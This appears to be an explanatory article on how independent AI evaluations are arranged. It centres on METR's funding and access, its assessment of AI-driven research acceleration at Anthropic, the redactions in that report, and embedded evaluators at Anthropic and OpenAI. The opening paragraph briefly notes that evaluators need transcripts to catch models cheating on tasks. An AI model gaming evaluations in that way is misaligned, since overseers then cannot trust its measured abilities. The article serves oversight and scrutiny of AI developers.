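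An evaluation's independence depends on who pays for it, who chooses the tasks, who runs the model, who sees the transcripts and who can block or edit the results. A company that chooses the tasks can pick ones that suit its model, and a company that runs the model can choose the scaffold, the budget and which runs to report. Evaluators need the transcripts to find cheating. A company with the right to edit the results could remove an unwelcome one even if all the other protections were in place.

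| Arrangement | Pays | Chooses tasks | Runs the model | Sees transcripts | Can edit or block results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company tests itself | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Company runs an outsider's benchmark | Company | Outsider | Company | Company | Company |
| Outsider tests the public product | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider, sometimes without the model's full reasoning | Usually nobody |
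| Outsider gets early access | Outsider, often with free tokens | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider, as far as the company allows | Company, within agreed limits |
| Outsider's staff work inside the company | Varies | Both, within an agreed scope | Either | Both, including some internal logs | Company, within agreed limits |

Companies that test themselves can still be candid. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. But readers cannot work out the real gain. When a company runs an outsider's benchmark, such as SWE-Bench Pro, the tasks are fixed but the company still controls everything else.

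Tests of the public product are the easiest to check, because anyone can buy it and repeat them. But they come too late for a customer or government that wants to know about a model before its release. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and its *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that these testers apply their own methods. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon under such an arrangement.

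An early version of a model may differ from the one customers get. METR began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and tested GPT-4 before its launch. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a warning from that time that ARC could not reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (extra training).

Early access also tends to come with limits on what the evaluator can publish. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR omitted some details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report. Sato, who answered readers' questions about the evaluation, listed these omissions and said none of them affected the conclusions.

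### METR's money and the gaps in its coverage

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluating companies' models. In August 2026, it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many evaluators are small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

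METR accepts free access and tokens from AI companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. With $71 million it could presumably buy many of those tokens, but donations can't buy access to an unreleased model. A company that disliked METR's findings could refuse it access next time, and that risk probably puts more pressure on METR than the free tokens do.

METR has nevertheless criticised companies that give it access. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before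 automating it fully.

Access also influences which models METR covers. A list alongside METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes 15 evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Companies cooperated in 12 of them. METR did the other three, of Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, without any company's involvement.

METR's limited capacity also leaves some recent models off its time-horizon chart, and Metavert notes that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol no 80% horizon. Missing models can leave customers without information and distort the trend. If the leading model of a given month is absent, a weaker one appears to lead, and progress looks slower until METR measures the next leader.

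The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. Shared conditions make it harder for a company to choose the evaluator that asks for the least. They can't guarantee a good evaluation, because an evaluator with full access and freedom to publish may still use flawed tasks.

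### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's deepest look inside an AI company ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Anthropic has set a threshold for its own research, reached when AI speeds up the work enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In an August risk report, Anthropic said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two.

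METR published its findings on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Zvi quotes a summary of what its staff could see, which included:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amount agents spent on them
- past improvements in the efficiency of algorithms, data and computing
- the computing power used for training in each field
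- staff numbers, and records crediting advances to particular people
- internal surveys, counts of code and spending on agents over time
- documents about research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on a wide but agreed range of subjects

The Indian Express reports that the internal models included three unreleased ones that Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Anthropic denied a small number of METR's requests for data, and METR described the information it received as "relatively narrow".

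METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate, that the pace has doubled, has a range of 1.3 to 3. It covers only well-specified tasks and draws partly on evidence METR could not publish.

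The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not launched. But outsiders can't recalculate that figure. As hugobowne points out in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

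METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already increasing its use of computing power before October 2025. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. Progress also sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours by itself, which suggests that AI played a role.

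METR's best guess is that Anthropic's own use of AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast. METR stresses that the 80% is very uncertain, and Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* notes that its researchers did not all agree on the causes.

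Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. It does not yet contribute autonomously to the most important parts of training, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. One researcher described colleagues finding promising directions because they could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. There, people supplied the ideas and judged the results. The doubling is therefore good evidence that agents have become more useful to researchers, but only indirect evidence that they need less help.

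In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 had been about half that. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, all the work would take 54% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/12), so the company would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

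METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of compute, data or ideas for better algorithms, and found no significant ones. It has little confidence in this finding because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Xataka, the removed evidence included estimates of how much faster training had become, how much of the progress came from compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and analysis of several bottlenecks.

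Anthropic could not change METR's overall conclusions about risk. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. According to a translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

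Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a plausible reason to hide how the company achieved its gains but a weaker reason to hide their size, since a competitor could learn little about the methods from a single number for the training speedup.

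METR separately reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." Using Anthropic's private numbers, METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97. The company's "less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but readers could hardly have guessed how close to two the figure was. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market launch that it has crossed its threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

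### Other explanations for the acceleration

Some sceptics object that METR's public report lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions. They also argue that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be driving much of its progress and growing faster than that progress. If spending had tripled while progress doubled, for example, each dollar would be buying a third less progress than before. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions two of these sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who were giving personal views.

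METR's finding on training compute does not settle this, because a company also spends on experiments, staff and the agents that help its researchers. Spending on any of these could have grown faster while training compute grew at its old rate. The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays for thousands more hours of agent work, the result comes from both AI and spending. Anthropic redacted the breakdown of progress by compute, data and algorithms, which would help to separate the two explanations.

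The philosopher Toby Ord reads the benchmark scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. That is just below METR's interval for the index but inside its wider range of 1.3 to 3.

METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a figure of around two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. If that is true, critics can test only the weaker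 part of METR's case.

Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists several more possibilities: saturated benchmarks, training aimed at the measures themselves, a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning, and diminishing returns to money or hardware. METR acknowledges that its index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow. If growth before October 2025 was 25% below its normal rate, an apparent acceleration of 1.9 shrinks to about 1.4. Anthropic's acceleration does look smaller against its rivals' models than against its own past, which would make sense if it was catching up.

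The index could also be too low. Maths scores have not sped up much, even though models have begun to solve famous open problems. METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. The published evidence for faster progress is much stronger than the evidence for any exact multiple or for the 80% share for AI.

Even an accurate multiple would not show that progress will keep speeding up. Cheryl Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models the process as a set of feedback loops and multiplies the effects around each one. Suppose AI that is 1% better makes research 0.5% more productive, and research that is 1% more productive makes AI 0.8% better. A 1% improvement in AI then leads to a further 0.4% improvement, and each round adds less than the one before. A rough calculation with data available in September 2026 suggested that the loops were not yet strong enough to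 sustain acceleration by themselves, though they seemed to be getting stronger. The model also allows for AI that improves at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving at broader work.

### Resident evaluators and hired auditors

Anthropic has since agreed to a more lasting arrangement, separate from the 11-week investigation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

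OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Using four organisations makes OpenAI less reliant on the judgement and capacity of any one. If their scopes differ, important subjects could still be covered by only one assessor or by none.

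METR is part of both arrangements, which should help it compare the two companies. It also means that much of what the public knows about both will depend on one nonprofit. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and in one of them attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target.

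The US government has also asked for outside checks. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to hire outside auditors by December 31. A company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, a problem that METR avoids by refusing payment. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An audit of internal controls might check whether a company follows its safety procedures without measuring how much its agents can do alone.

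### What readers gain from deeper access

METR could measure three models that the public had never seen only because it had access to Anthropic. Those models' scores made it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump. Deeper access also let METR find out that agents mostly assisted researchers, which it could not have learned from benchmark scores.

Readers cannot check the redacted evidence for any mistakes METR made. Outsiders could reanalyse METR's time-horizon data, but only METR and Anthropic can reanalyse the redacted evidence, and METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

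METR's record is a reason to trust that it did not simply repeat what Anthropic wanted. It had publicly criticised the company's February report, and in November it said the August one understated the acceleration. Anthropic's interest is hard to judge, because a finding that its AI doubles the pace of research may impress investors shortly before a stock market launch but also puts pressure on the company to adopt the safety measures it had promised.

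A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could catch errors without giving secrets to competitors, although the public would still have to trust both. Companies could also publish more, and Wu lists data they could measure and feasibly share. Zvi goes further and supports having Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. For now, readers can give most weight to findings that others can reproduce. They can treat METR's conclusions from hidden evidence as the opinion of well-informed experts, worth more than a company's announcement but less than published data.
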